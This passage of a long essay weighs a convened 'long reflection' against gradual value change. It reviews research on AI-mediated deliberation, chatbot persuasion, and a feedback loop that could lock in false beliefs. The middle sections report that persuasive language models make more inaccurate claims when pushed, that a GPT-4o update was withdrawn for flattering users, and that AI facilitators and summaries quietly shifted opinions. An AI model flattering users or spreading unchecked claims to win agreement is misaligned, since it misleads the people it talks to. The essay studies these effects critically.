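The chance that a long reflection ends depends on the rule for ending it. Suppose ten blocs of countries vote on whether to stop, each with a 90 per cent chance of voting yes, independently of the others. If all ten must agree, the reflection ends 35 per cent of the time. If seven are enough, it ends about 99 per cent of the time. But if people have grown attached to the static world and each bloc is only 50 per cent likely to vote yes, the seven-bloc rule ends it 17 per cent of the time. A better rule would set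 an end date in advance and require a large majority to extend it, although a regime that controlled the whole world might ignore the date.

A static world might also be a bad place to think. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that people reason carefully partly because they suffer from their mistakes. Foolish beliefs make a tribe hunt badly or a firm lose money. The essay adds that without growth, groups can gain only by taking from one another, so they use moral arguments to fight for larger shares. It concludes that reflection should go on alongside economic growth and space settlement.

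The essay makes a plausible point about growth but puts too much faith in competition. Fierce competition among European states and merchants in the eighteenth century made them better at running the slave trade. The essay also admits that a long reflection might not prohibit growth, and that its criticism addresses one of several interpretations.

### Restraint on a few decisions

Hanson's argument that a long reflection would require world government assumes that the reflection must prevent every change that would be very hard to reverse. But how much control a reflection needs depends on which decisions it postpones. Ord is concerned with steps that could fix much of humanity's future, and the spread of cars is not obviously one of them. Hanson quotes Ord's guess that humanity could be secure with the "bare minimum" of binding international rules, enough to stop one or two countries from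 endangering everyone else.

| Decision | Who could take it | Would others notice in time? | Control needed to postpone it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending settlers to another star | At first, a few states or companies | Probably, since preparations would be large and slow | An agreement among those few, with inspections |
| Making inherited changes to human bodies | Many clinics and parents | Often not | Strict medical rules in nearly every country |
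| Ordinary changes in work, family life and taste | Everyone | Often only afterwards | Supervision of daily life |

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is a small example of restraint on one decision. It suspended disputes over who owns the continent, and no world government enforces it. But Antarctica had little that anyone urgently wanted, whereas the first settlers of the galaxy would have the motive Stocker described for breaking an agreement. The interview notes for Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* list strong global coordination as a separate option from world government. They also list defensive advantage, where defending is easier than attacking, so countries that waited would have less to fear from those that did not.

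Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for limited times while they consider especially important decisions, which is close to a short version of Ord's proposal. They still disagree, mostly about how long the restraint should last and whether people can identify the important decisions in advance. Hanson has the stronger argument about changes to bodies and lifespans, because millions of people would want those changes for themselves and would not wait for centuries.

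### The lock-in paradox

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill accepts that reflection requires locking in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox. Otherwise, he expects the ideologies behind the strongest armies to suppress all the others. He wants to protect free speech and fairly free migration, and suggests that international rules might have to stop any one country from becoming too populous.

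Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book, distinguishes two ways values could stop changing. An immortal ruler could take over the world and impose its values, or competition could eventually make the fittest values the most common. MacAskill wants strong central powers to prevent competition from doing this, but Hanson thinks those powers would make a takeover more likely. He expects competition to produce uniform values slowly, and regulators of competition to produce them much faster. He also thinks many people who want such regulation are really hoping to preserve present values, though he doesn't think this of MacAskill. He grants that more deliberation probably would not hurt.

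This is a serious objection to the population limit, which some authority above the states would have to enforce. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that the limit might force the United States to stop admitting immigrants. Migration would then no longer show where people prefer to live, which is one of the things MacAskill hopes to learn from it. The objection is much weaker against protecting free speech, since each country can do so separately and doing so makes it harder for anyone to impose a single set of values.

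Schliesser's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) criticises MacAskill for treating technology as the cause of lock-in and neglecting institutions that prevent empire and keep cultures diverse. MacAskill's favourite example of open debate is China's Hundred Schools of Thought, and Schliesser notes that historians also call that age the Warring States period. Divided power allowed many philosophies to flourish, but it came with constant war. Schliesser thinks there are other ways to sustain diversity, such as freedom of speech. His argument suggests that rules that keep power divided are safer to make permanent than rules that need a single enforcer, so a reflection could rely mainly on the former.

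Hanson faces a version of the paradox too. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, on Overcoming Bias, he can't think of a more promising remedy for cultural drift than futarchy, his proposal that governments choose policies by betting markets. But he warns that governments this capable could do without much of the competition that keeps cultures healthy, and that this might even lead to a world government.

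Goldstein and Salib also want to lock in some rules. They expect liberal institutions to need updating, "perhaps radically", once AI systems take part in politics. If every AI system had a vote, whoever could buy the most computing power could buy elections, so they consider limiting AI systems' share of the vote or how fast people may copy them. They think constitutions would probably have to entrench such rules so that ordinary majorities could not change them. The right rules depend partly on whether AI systems have a welfare that matters morally, which neither prices nor elections can establish. Somebody would have to consider that question before writing the rules, and a constitutional convention with that task would be a convened reflection.

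## Talking values over with AI systems

AI systems already take part in politics, mostly by talking to people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and that some of their conversations are about politics. Someone who thinks gradual value change can substitute for a long reflection could hope that these conversations will supply the reflection that nobody organizes.

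Chatbots could plausibly help people think through their values. A chatbot costs little, is available at any hour, and can go over the same question as often as someone likes. It can put the case against cages to a farmer and explain to a campaigner what the farmer would lose. It could also mediate between people who disagree, which trained humans can do for only a few groups at a time. If billions of people used chatbots in this way, moral learning might depend less on small groups like the Quakers or on bursts of news coverage. But conversations can also change people's values for bad reasons, so it matters why people change their minds when they talk to a chatbot.

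### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested AI mediation in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. It works like a mediator who sees each party separately:

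1. About five people each write a private paragraph on a question, such as whether the voting age should be 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predictions to run a simulated election, which decides what the group sees.
3. The group ranks the statements, and each person privately criticises the winner.
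4. The system drafts new statements in light of the criticisms. The group ranks these and compares the new winner with the old one.

The researchers compared the system with human mediators, one picked at random from the members of each of 75 groups. The mediators received some training and were offered a bonus for statements the group preferred. The other members preferred the system's statement 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were amateurs, so this does not show that the system is better than a professional.

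People also changed their positions. The gap between the percentages on each side of a question grew by about 8 points on average, equivalent to about four people in a group of 100 moving to the larger side. People who only read one another's opinions did not move closer together. However, groups also converged in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

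The system's statements reflected minority as well as majority opinions. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Even so, majorities grew more often than minorities. In a further trial with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, separate groups moved in the same direction on five of nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that a slant in the system's statements caused these shifts.

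The groups may still have shared a bias, since they all came from one country and used the same system. The system is also designed to find statements that people endorse, and people can endorse a mistake. In 1792, a group of Liverpool carpenters would probably have easily agreed to support the slave trade. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that it does nothing to inform participants. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can lead to ill-informed statements, and recommend using the system within a larger process with other safeguards.

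Other critics object to the aim of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) partly answers this by defining common ground as whatever participants accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it. A good statement can therefore set out where people still disagree. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes endorsing a statement weaker evidence that anyone's values have changed.

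### Trials of 2026

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that asks people questions instead of giving them answers. In the study, 1,173 Americans discussed one of three policies by text in groups of three. One of the policies was work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with the chatbot, which asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a third set watched an unrelated video.

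The groups that had used the chatbot gave better reasons and made more effort to find agreement, according to a standard index of the quality of political debate. About 62 per cent of them scored above the median group that had watched the video. Writing alone did not improve the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did. The chatbot helped only in groups whose members disagreed to begin with.

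People's opinions moved by the same amount from start to finish in all three conditions, about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot did not steer anyone. It is also a reason not to claim that people learned more from the chatbot, though they may have ended up with better reasons for their views. One weakness of the scoring is that the same language model ran the chatbot and graded the discussions. The researchers compared its grades with another model's and with human judgements, but the human check covered only 108 messages.

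AI mediation does not always help. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people, in groups of three, to divide real donations between charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups agreed closely without them, but they changed where the money went. With one type of facilitator, the share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower than in groups with no facilitator. Transcripts suggest that the facilitators repeated participants' unusual proposals when summing up, which made those proposals look more serious. Participants said the facilitators helped everyone to be heard, but the talking was no more evenly shared with a facilitator than without one.

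This finding complicates an otherwise promising experiment. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's personal experiences of a policy and displays them to others. Among 181 participants, those who explored the display thought a decision was more legitimate, even though it went against their own preference. Reading about other people's lives is the sort of input moral learning needs. But if participants can feel included when their actual inclusion hasn't changed, their feeling that a process is legitimate is not enough to show that it is fair.

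In all these trials, somebody chose the question, recruited the participants and set a procedure. This makes them small convened reflections, so their successes support the version of the substitute view that uses convened bodies as a complement to gradual change. The strong version needs evidence about conversations that nobody arranged.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Some people who arrange conversations with AI systems will want to win votes or sell something. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Asking a model to give facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for simply asking it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring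 the argument to the individual added less than a point.

The models that made the most claims also tended to make less accurate ones, so this finding is less encouraging than it first looks for anyone who hopes that people respond to reasons. Overall, 81 per cent of claims were accurate. When the researchers asked one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue from facts, its accuracy was 62 per cent, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would produce about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or between six and seven, would be inaccurate. An average conversation contains about one inaccurate claim. The false claims did not seem to win people over, since telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive. Models seem to make more mistakes when pushed to produce more facts, and the people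 they talk to don't notice.

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support this explanation. They compared language models with human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points further. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' typing speed and message length, its advantage over the same debaters, who had since received extra coaching, disappeared. The model made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37.

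When more of the AI's claims were false, participants were barely more likely to feel that it had lied. Their sense of having learned a lot was also as closely linked to false claims as to true ones. Participants responded to what they took to be evidence, which is how moral learning works, but it arrived faster than they could check it. The quality of their conclusions therefore depended on whoever had built and instructed the model.

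Five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A lasting shift of 1.9 points from a single conversation, typically of 14 minutes, is not trivial, since cohort replacement would take about two and a half years to produce it at the speed assumed earlier. But the participants were paid to take part, and few people may choose to have long arguments about politics otherwise. The issues were also mostly policies, and people can change their minds about a policy without changing their values.

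A study in *Nature* examined how chatbots affect voters' views of actual candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her. According to The Spokesman-Review, chatbots arguing for right-leaning politicians made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

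Chatbots can also influence people without anyone intending it. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which people's social and political opinions shifted after they read the summaries popular chatbots gave in reply to simple questions about historical events. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this happened even when the facts were correct. Any summary has to leave most things out, and the choice of what to keep can influence a reader as much as a false claim.

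### Flattery and delegation

A good partner in reflection sometimes tells people what they do not want to hear. Developers train chatbots partly on which replies users prefer, and users tend to prefer agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering, and said the company had relied too heavily on users' short-term reactions. *AI Pandering* (2026) raises the concern that chatbots, unlike search engines, adapt to what a user has already said and could give people with different politics different pictures of the world.

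*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a trial with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 could make political attitudes weaker but not stronger. This is mildly reassuring about the risk that flattery from AI systems will entrench people's existing views. It would be good news for reflection if people became less certain because they had understood the other side, but confusion also makes people less certain.

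Users can also leave the thinking to AI. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediation still requires people to read, write and return as a discussion develops, so human attention limits how many can take part. It proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would make it possible to consult far more people, and the trade-off might be worthwhile for settling a bus timetable. For questions of value, it resembles the shortcut through obedient AI systems that MacAskill thought reckless. The representative could describe its user's present views accurately, but the user would not have reflected on them.

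### Whose opinions, and how many

Widespread discussion with chatbots would be less useful if they all gave the same few opinions. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and other researchers asked language models questions from American opinion surveys and compared the answers with those of about 60 social groups. The models' answers poorly matched the views of some groups, such as people over 65. Models trained further on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated and better-off Americans. The same year, a team at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compared models' answers with surveys from many countries. By default the answers were most similar to opinions in the United States and some European and South American countries.

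Those models are now obsolete, and current ones may have different biases. Some bias is unavoidable, because a model that has to give one answer to a divisive question cannot match everyone's view. A farmer in Pakistan who discusses obedience in children with a chatbot may therefore mostly encounter the views of people unlike him. That could usefully challenge his own views, but it will not be an exchange unless those people also hear his reasons.

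People's writing may also become more alike. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write argumentative essays with and without a language model. Essays written with a model trained on human feedback were more alike than essays people wrote alone, mainly because the model's contributions were alike. The sentences people wrote themselves were as varied as when they wrote alone. So a country's newspapers and school essays could come to sound the same while its people still disagreed. That might make the disagreement harder to notice, and people need to notice it to correct an error that most of them share.

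### The Lock-in Hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines a feedback loop between AI systems and their users. Developers train models on what people write and prefer, the models influence what people think, and developers train the next models on people's altered views. Users treat a chatbot as an independent adviser, so when it repeats their own opinion, they count it as fresh evidence. The paper hypothesizes that a whole population could become confident of a false belief in this way and then be very hard to correct.

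In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking measurements that contain random errors. In every round the AI combines everyone's stated beliefs, giving each a weight a compared with its own evidence. Each person then combines their own evidence with the AI's answer, which they give a weight b. If there are n people, the group is sure to settle on a false belief when

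n × a × b > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence grows or shrinks on each round trip from the people to the AI and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, it is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. Old confidence then quadruples on each round trip while each new measurement adds only a fixed amount, so the errors in the early measurements soon outweigh everything people find out later. With both weights at 0.05, the factor is 0.25, so old confidence fades and the group finds the truth.

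Qiu and colleagues consider this a fairly weak condition, since with 100 people the weights need only exceed 0.1. But they acknowledge that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, and that an AI system might too. If it gave all its users together the weight of one fully trusted person, the loop would grow only if users trusted its answers more than their own evidence. The model also leaves out outside checks, such as fact-checking, and assumes that there is a truth to measure. If there is none, the loop would still produce agreement, but the result could not be an error.

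To see how this might work in ordinary language, the researchers simulated 100 people with a small language model. Each simulated person held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young. In every round they consulted an "authority" that seemed to have expertise but only summed up the group's opinions. On all four topics, opinions ended up bunched near one extreme. This shows that the loop is possible, but the simulated people were instructed how far to trust the authority, and unlike real people, they didn't talk to one another, read or have experiences.

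The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted millions of concepts from the conversations and sorted them into a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader clusters nearer the root. They concentrated on the 2.5 per cent of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion. Their main measure, lineage diversity, depends on how closely related two randomly chosen concepts are:

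D = (log T − log R) / log T

Here T is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and R is the average, over pairs of concepts, of T divided by the size of the smallest cluster that contains both. Suppose the tree has 10,000 concepts. If two random concepts usually have only the root in common, R is 1 and D is 1. If every pair falls within a cluster of 100, R is 100 and D is 0.5. If people only ever mention one concept, D is 0.

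The value-related concepts in users' messages to GPT-4 became less diverse over the year, but those in messages to the cheaper GPT-3.5 became more diverse. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have been learning to use a versatile tool for more purposes, and they leave open how this trend towards diversity interacts with the feedback loop. People may also have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, though the researchers doubt that this explains such a large difference in value-related concepts.

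They then examined the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. If the loop exists, a version trained on newer human data should speed up the loss of diversity. On their main measure, the trend turned down at all three switches they could test. For the most active users, all six versions of the analysis found an effect in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. Other measures gave mixed results for one of the switches, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary because other things may have changed at the same time.

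What people type to a chatbot is also an imperfect measure of what they value. Someone who asks about abortion every day for a month lowers the diversity of the messages without changing any opinion, and two people who ask about the same thing may want opposite answers. The World Values Survey measures opinions directly, but its latest completed wave ended in 2022, when hardly anyone had used a chatbot. The hypothesis is a good reason to repeat the survey with questions about chatbot use, but so far the evidence that people's values are converging is weak.

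### What would make it reflection

Under Qiu and colleagues' formula, one safeguard is to use many independent models. If the 100 people in the example used ten systems with ten users each, the result would be 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and no loop would take hold. But if the ten companies trained their models on the same web pages, including text written by each other's models, the systems would not be fully independent and would partly recreate the single loop. Personalised chatbots do not solve the problem either, since one person and a chatbot can form a small loop if their mutual trust is high enough.

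The input must also come from sources other than opinion. A chatbot could give users testimony from people a policy has harmed, as Fulay's system does, or results from places that have tried the policy. It could also present the best opposing reasons slowly enough for people to check them. A drawback is that participants felt they learned less from the slower model, although some of what they thought they had learned at full speed was false.

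People may listen to opposing reasons more readily when the speaker surprises them. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,983 Americans that separately varied a chatbot's apparent party and its position on an issue. Polarisation fell when the chatbot took a position people didn't expect from that party. The method is an awkward model for honest discussion, because a chatbot does not belong to a party.

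Users could discount a model's bias more easily if developers disclosed the values they train into it. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda. In the version of Claude's constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that a small nudge could have a large effect. These documents let outsiders criticise a company's intentions, but they are less useful for detecting unintended influence, such as the facilitators' effect on donations, which seems to have come from a habit in summarising. To detect such influence, companies or independent researchers would need to measure how users' opinions move after ordinary conversations and publish the results for each model. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that merely telling people a message comes from an AI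 system does not seem to make it less persuasive.

Even with these safeguards, people would have to want this kind of conversation. Li and colleagues had to design their chatbot to ask questions, because commercial chatbots are built to answer them. Someone who finds the questions tiresome can switch to a chatbot that gives answers, and companies competing for users have little reason to withhold them.

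## Values that nobody chose

People who switch to a chatbot that gives answers do so on purpose, and the public may reflect less as a result, though none of them decided that it should. Critics object that gradual value change is not deliberate, but this objection is stronger for some meanings of "deliberate" than for others.

### Three meanings of "deliberate"

A change has intended steps if the people who made it meant to do what they did. It has an intended direction if somebody aimed at the overall result. It is endorsed on reflection if people would approve of the result after thinking it through with good information, even if nobody aimed at it. A change can have one of these properties without the others.

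| Change | Intended steps? | Intended direction? | Endorsed on reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition of the British slave trade | Yes | Yes, by the campaigners | Yes |
| Soviet collectivisation of farming | Yes | Yes, by the government | No |
| Falling birth rates | Mostly | Rarely | Disputed |
| English losing most of its word endings | No | No | Probably |

A planned change can turn out badly, as collectivisation did, and people can be content with something nobody planned, such as the English language. A defender of gradual change can therefore admit that it often lacks an intended direction but still claim that people would endorse most of its results. Critics can reply that intended steps often lead to results people would reject, or that something is missing even when people approve.

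### The railway at Ithaca

In his 1966 article "The Tyranny of Small Decisions", the economist Alfred Kahn described how steps that people intend can lead to a result they don't want. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, in New York State. The trains were slow and uncomfortable but ran in any weather, so people travelled by car, bus or plane in good weather and relied on the train in bad. The line earned too little to continue and closed in May 1959, to the dismay of its passengers, as Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts.

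Suppose, with invented figures, that the line costs $200,000 a year to run and 10,000 people use it. Each buys two $5 tickets a year, so the railway takes in $100,000 and closes. But each would have paid up to $30 a year to keep the train available for bad days, or $300,000 in total. If each had bought $20 worth of tickets a year in advance, the railway would have covered its costs and every passenger would have been better off.

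No traveller's choice on any given day was a mistake. One extra ticket would have covered only a twenty-thousandth of the shortfall, so someone who took the train to save the line would have had a worse journey and almost certainly not have saved it. Passengers decided one trip at a time, but the railway had to make a single decision about whether to keep running. Kahn argued that people who each choose the car may not want the combined result, and might have voted against it if asked.

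Values can disappear in the same way. Suppose a thousand families in a valley speak a minority language, and all of them would be sorry to see it die. Speaking the national language at home helps each child a little at school, and no single household determines whether the old language survives. If every family switches, they all lose something they valued.

This criticism of undirected change is stronger than most because it judges the result by the values people already have, so critics do not need to know what is truly good. But passengers' dismay is weak evidence that closing the line was wrong. If each had been willing to pay only $15, they would have raised $150,000, and closing the line would have been sensible even though everyone regretted it. People also tend to exaggerate what they would pay when they do not have to pay it. Where the loss is real, a modest remedy may be enough.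 Ithaca needed someone to propose a subsidy or a scheme for selling annual passes before 1959.

### Futures shaped by competition

A town can vote to save its railway because no rival gains by refusing to join in. Where people compete, some do gain by refusing, which makes an unwanted change harder to stop. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, but it must differ persistently and significantly from what the dominant actors would have chosen beforehand, had they been able to. A compromise between them counts as chosen even if it fully satisfies none of them. So does competition that somebody sets up for a purpose, such as an election.

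Assadi's main example is the spread of farming. If a valley can feed 50 foragers or 500 farmers, the farmers can usually take the next valley when their numbers grow and they want more land. The foragers there must leave, die or start farming too. Over thousands of years, competition for land turned nearly everyone into farmers, although early farmers had poorer diets and more disease than foragers. Jared Diamond, a popular writer on human history, called farming the worst mistake in the history of the human race. Assadi objects that it was not a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. He presents this account as a plausible reading of the evidence, and other accounts may give more weight to people who took up farming willingly.

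Assadi imagines the same kind of selection in a future world run by digital minds that people can copy and modify cheaply. The most productive minds would multiply, so such minds might come to love work or to dread doing it badly. In an extreme case that he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they would lose conscious experience because it did not help them compete. People might build such minds one at a time for good commercial reasons without wanting a world of unconscious workers.

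Assadi gives three ways to prevent an evolutionary future:

- **World government.** A single authority could ban practices that give an advantage but that people do not want. It could also become a tyranny with no outside world to compare itself with.
- **Strong coordination between states.** Competitors can agree to hold back and enforce the agreement themselves. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for fishing spots and moving one spot along each day. States find this harder, because they hide their strength from one another and cannot easily bind themselves to keep a promise.
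- **Strong defensive advantage.** If defending is much easier than attacking, a group can ignore its rivals and live as it likes. The sea once gave foragers on the remote Andaman Islands this kind of protection from farmers.

He then reasons that if an evolutionary future is inevitable without a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage, its probability is at least the probability that all three are missing. Someone might put the chance of no world government at 70 per cent, of no strong coordination in that case at 70 per cent, and of no strong defensive advantage if both are missing at 60 per cent. Assuming humanity survives, the chance that all three are missing is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 29 per cent. To get below 1 per cent, someone would have to think each of the three about 80 per cent likely, given that the earlier ones were missing.

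The arithmetic is sound, but the condition is doubtful. Many practices survive today despite being a competitive handicap. Assadi's own example is that countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He replies that modern people can sustain such choices because they are rich and because technology changes too fast for selection to catch up, and that both conditions may be temporary. He may be right, but his conclusion then depends on a forecast about the very long run.

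He also admits that if competition has shaped history much more than decisions have, a decision to stop competition will probably fail too. This would be a problem for a long reflection as well as for gradual change.

### Why being chosen might matter

Even if a future that nobody chose turns out well, critics can still give three reasons to regret the lack of a choice, based on autonomy, reliability and legitimacy.

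Most people would resent having someone else choose their spouse, even if the marriage were happy, because they want to shape their own lives. If humanity is a single agent, as Ord pictures it, the same may be true of the species. But humanity is not a person, and a collective choice can leave individuals with less control than they had before. In a vote among eight billion people, one ballot almost never changes the result, while in ordinary life a woman can decide for herself whether to marry or what to believe. Competition, however, can take such choices away. A forager surrounded by farmers could keep foraging only until they wanted the land. Autonomy is therefore a good reason to oppose change that takes away people's alternatives, but a poor reason to oppose all unplanned change.

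The argument from reliability is that a process which does not aim at the good will reach it only by luck. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill argues that a near-best future is very unlikely by default and that people would have to try hard to find out what is best and bring it about. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written with Fin Moorhouse, compares this to building aeroplanes. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers try to make them.

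An unguided process can hit a narrow target when doing so brings an advantage. Natural selection, for example, produced wings because flying helped animals survive and breed. The question is how often goodness brings such an advantage. Assadi accepts that goodness and advantage may be related, since today's world contains many good things and is largely a product of unguided processes, but he sees no reason to expect them to match perfectly.

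Gradual change also includes people who aim at the good, such as the Quakers who opposed the slave trade, so the fair complaint is that nothing ensures that such people win. Aiming at the good doesn't guarantee success either, as the Soviet planners showed. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be, and later settled on 5 to 10 per cent. These are personal judgements, but even at the higher figure he seems to expect most of the effort to fail or never to happen. The reliability argument also needs the target to be narrow, because if many futures would be about equally good, an unguided process could easily reach one of them.

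Legitimacy concerns whether people have reason to accept a result they dislike. Ireland's referendum on same-sex marriage may have changed few minds, but it let the losing side argue and be counted, and it gave the new law an authority that a shift in the polls would not have given it. When a custom changes without any decision, the people who lose out have nobody to hold accountable. But people usually demand legitimacy from those who exercise power over others. If a style of worship dies out because fewer people care for it, nobody has forced anything on the remaining worshippers, and it is hard to see who should have been asked for permission.

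### Approval after the fact

A defender could answer all three arguments by pointing out that people approve of most of the changes they have inherited. But this approval is hard to rely on, because the same changes shaped the values people use to judge them.

Suppose a society has yes-or-no answers to ten moral questions, and each generation reverses one answer at random. Someone alive today compares past societies by how many answers they share with her. On average, a society k generations ago shares this many:

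5 × (1 + 0.8^k)

If a society answers ten yes-or-no moral questions, and one answer picked at random flips in each generation, a woman looking back will find that the previous generation shared nine of her answers, the one before that about eight, and the generation five back between six and seven. People twenty generations ago shared about five, which is what chance would give. She will see steady progress out of ignorance, though the answers changed at random. Someone living at any other time would see the same progress toward their own answers.

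Forethought points out that people today are products of the process that led to modern Western values, so it is no surprise that they prefer those values to earlier ones. Had the Soviet Union won the Cold War, most people might now admire more authoritarian values and regard their spread as progress. The same effect can hide losses. If American women had continued to have at least four children on average, as they did until the late nineteenth century, the United States would now have more than a billion people. Total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, could count the smaller population as an enormous loss, but hardly anyone thinks of smaller families as a moral decline. Even people who are not utilitarians can see that the usual list of moral improvements leaves out losses that people with present values would not notice.

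Competition makes the problem worse because it can remove the people who would have objected. Few people now wish their ancestors had remained foragers, and most of the foragers who would have disagreed left no descendants. Assadi adds that if competition changes what people value, even a later generation that gains the power to choose will choose based on values that competition shaped.

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster studied a related problem in individuals in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to a fable in which a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called such a preference "adaptive", meaning that it adjusts to what a person can get, without the person's control or awareness. It differs from a deliberate effort to want less, such as a Stoic's. It also differs from learning, and Elster suggested that reversing the circumstances can help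 tell them apart. If a man moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer the city, he may have discovered its merits or merely got used to it. If he goes back and soon prefers the country again, he had probably got used to it.

Elster's idea needs careful handling, because anyone can dismiss contented people's opinions by calling them adaptive. It is safer to ask whether those people had a real alternative and whether they would have approved whatever the outcome. Before 1971, some Swiss women campaigned against women's suffrage, and critics could call that an adaptive preference. Women's later approval of having the vote deserves more weight, because women who preferred to leave politics to men could still choose not to vote.

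Later approval counts for very little in another case that Forethought describes. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the United States government put intense pressure on the church to end it. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, reported a divine revelation against polygamy, and the church gave it up. Most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy, probably sincerely, but their disapproval stems from a decision that the government forced. Small breakaway groups that rejected the change still think polygamy is right.

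Suppose that after such pressure 95 per cent of later members would approve of the change if it was right, and 90 per cent would approve if it was wrong. Someone who gave the change a 50 per cent chance of being right, and then met a member who approved, should raise that only to about 51 per cent. Ending polygamy may well have been right, but the case for it has to come from what the practice did to women and children.

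### What defenders can reply

Defenders of gradual change can answer that humanity would not be choosing its values through a convened body either. An assembly of 1,000 people would have one member for every eight million on Earth. Under Assadi's definition, humanity would have chosen its future even if a small group decided what goals to give powerful AI systems and those systems then ran the world. Most people would have had no more say in that decision than foragers had in the spread of farming.

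This reply is effective against anyone who thinks that convening a reflection is enough to make its result humanity's choice. It is less effective when the body that reflects answers to the public, as the Irish Convention did when its proposal went to a referendum. Voters in a referendum do not choose the agenda, but they can reject the proposal.

A second reply is that reflection may not have a single endpoint. Consistency reasoning does not settle which of two conflicting judgements to give up, so two careful people could start with the same opinions, resolve the same conflict in opposite ways and carry the difference into every later question. A body's conclusions might then depend on the order in which it considered its questions. People could hold another reflection to choose the right procedure, but that reflection would need a procedure too.

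For similar reasons, Forethought doubts that people who agree now will still agree after much more reflection. Two people who set out from the same spot on headings one degree apart will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and nearly two miles apart after a hundred miles. Present agreement may be misleading in the same way. People who think only pleasure matters and people who think only satisfied desires matter both want better health, because health contributes to pleasure and to satisfying desires. Once a society could provide as much health as anyone wanted, the two groups would want to build quite different lives.

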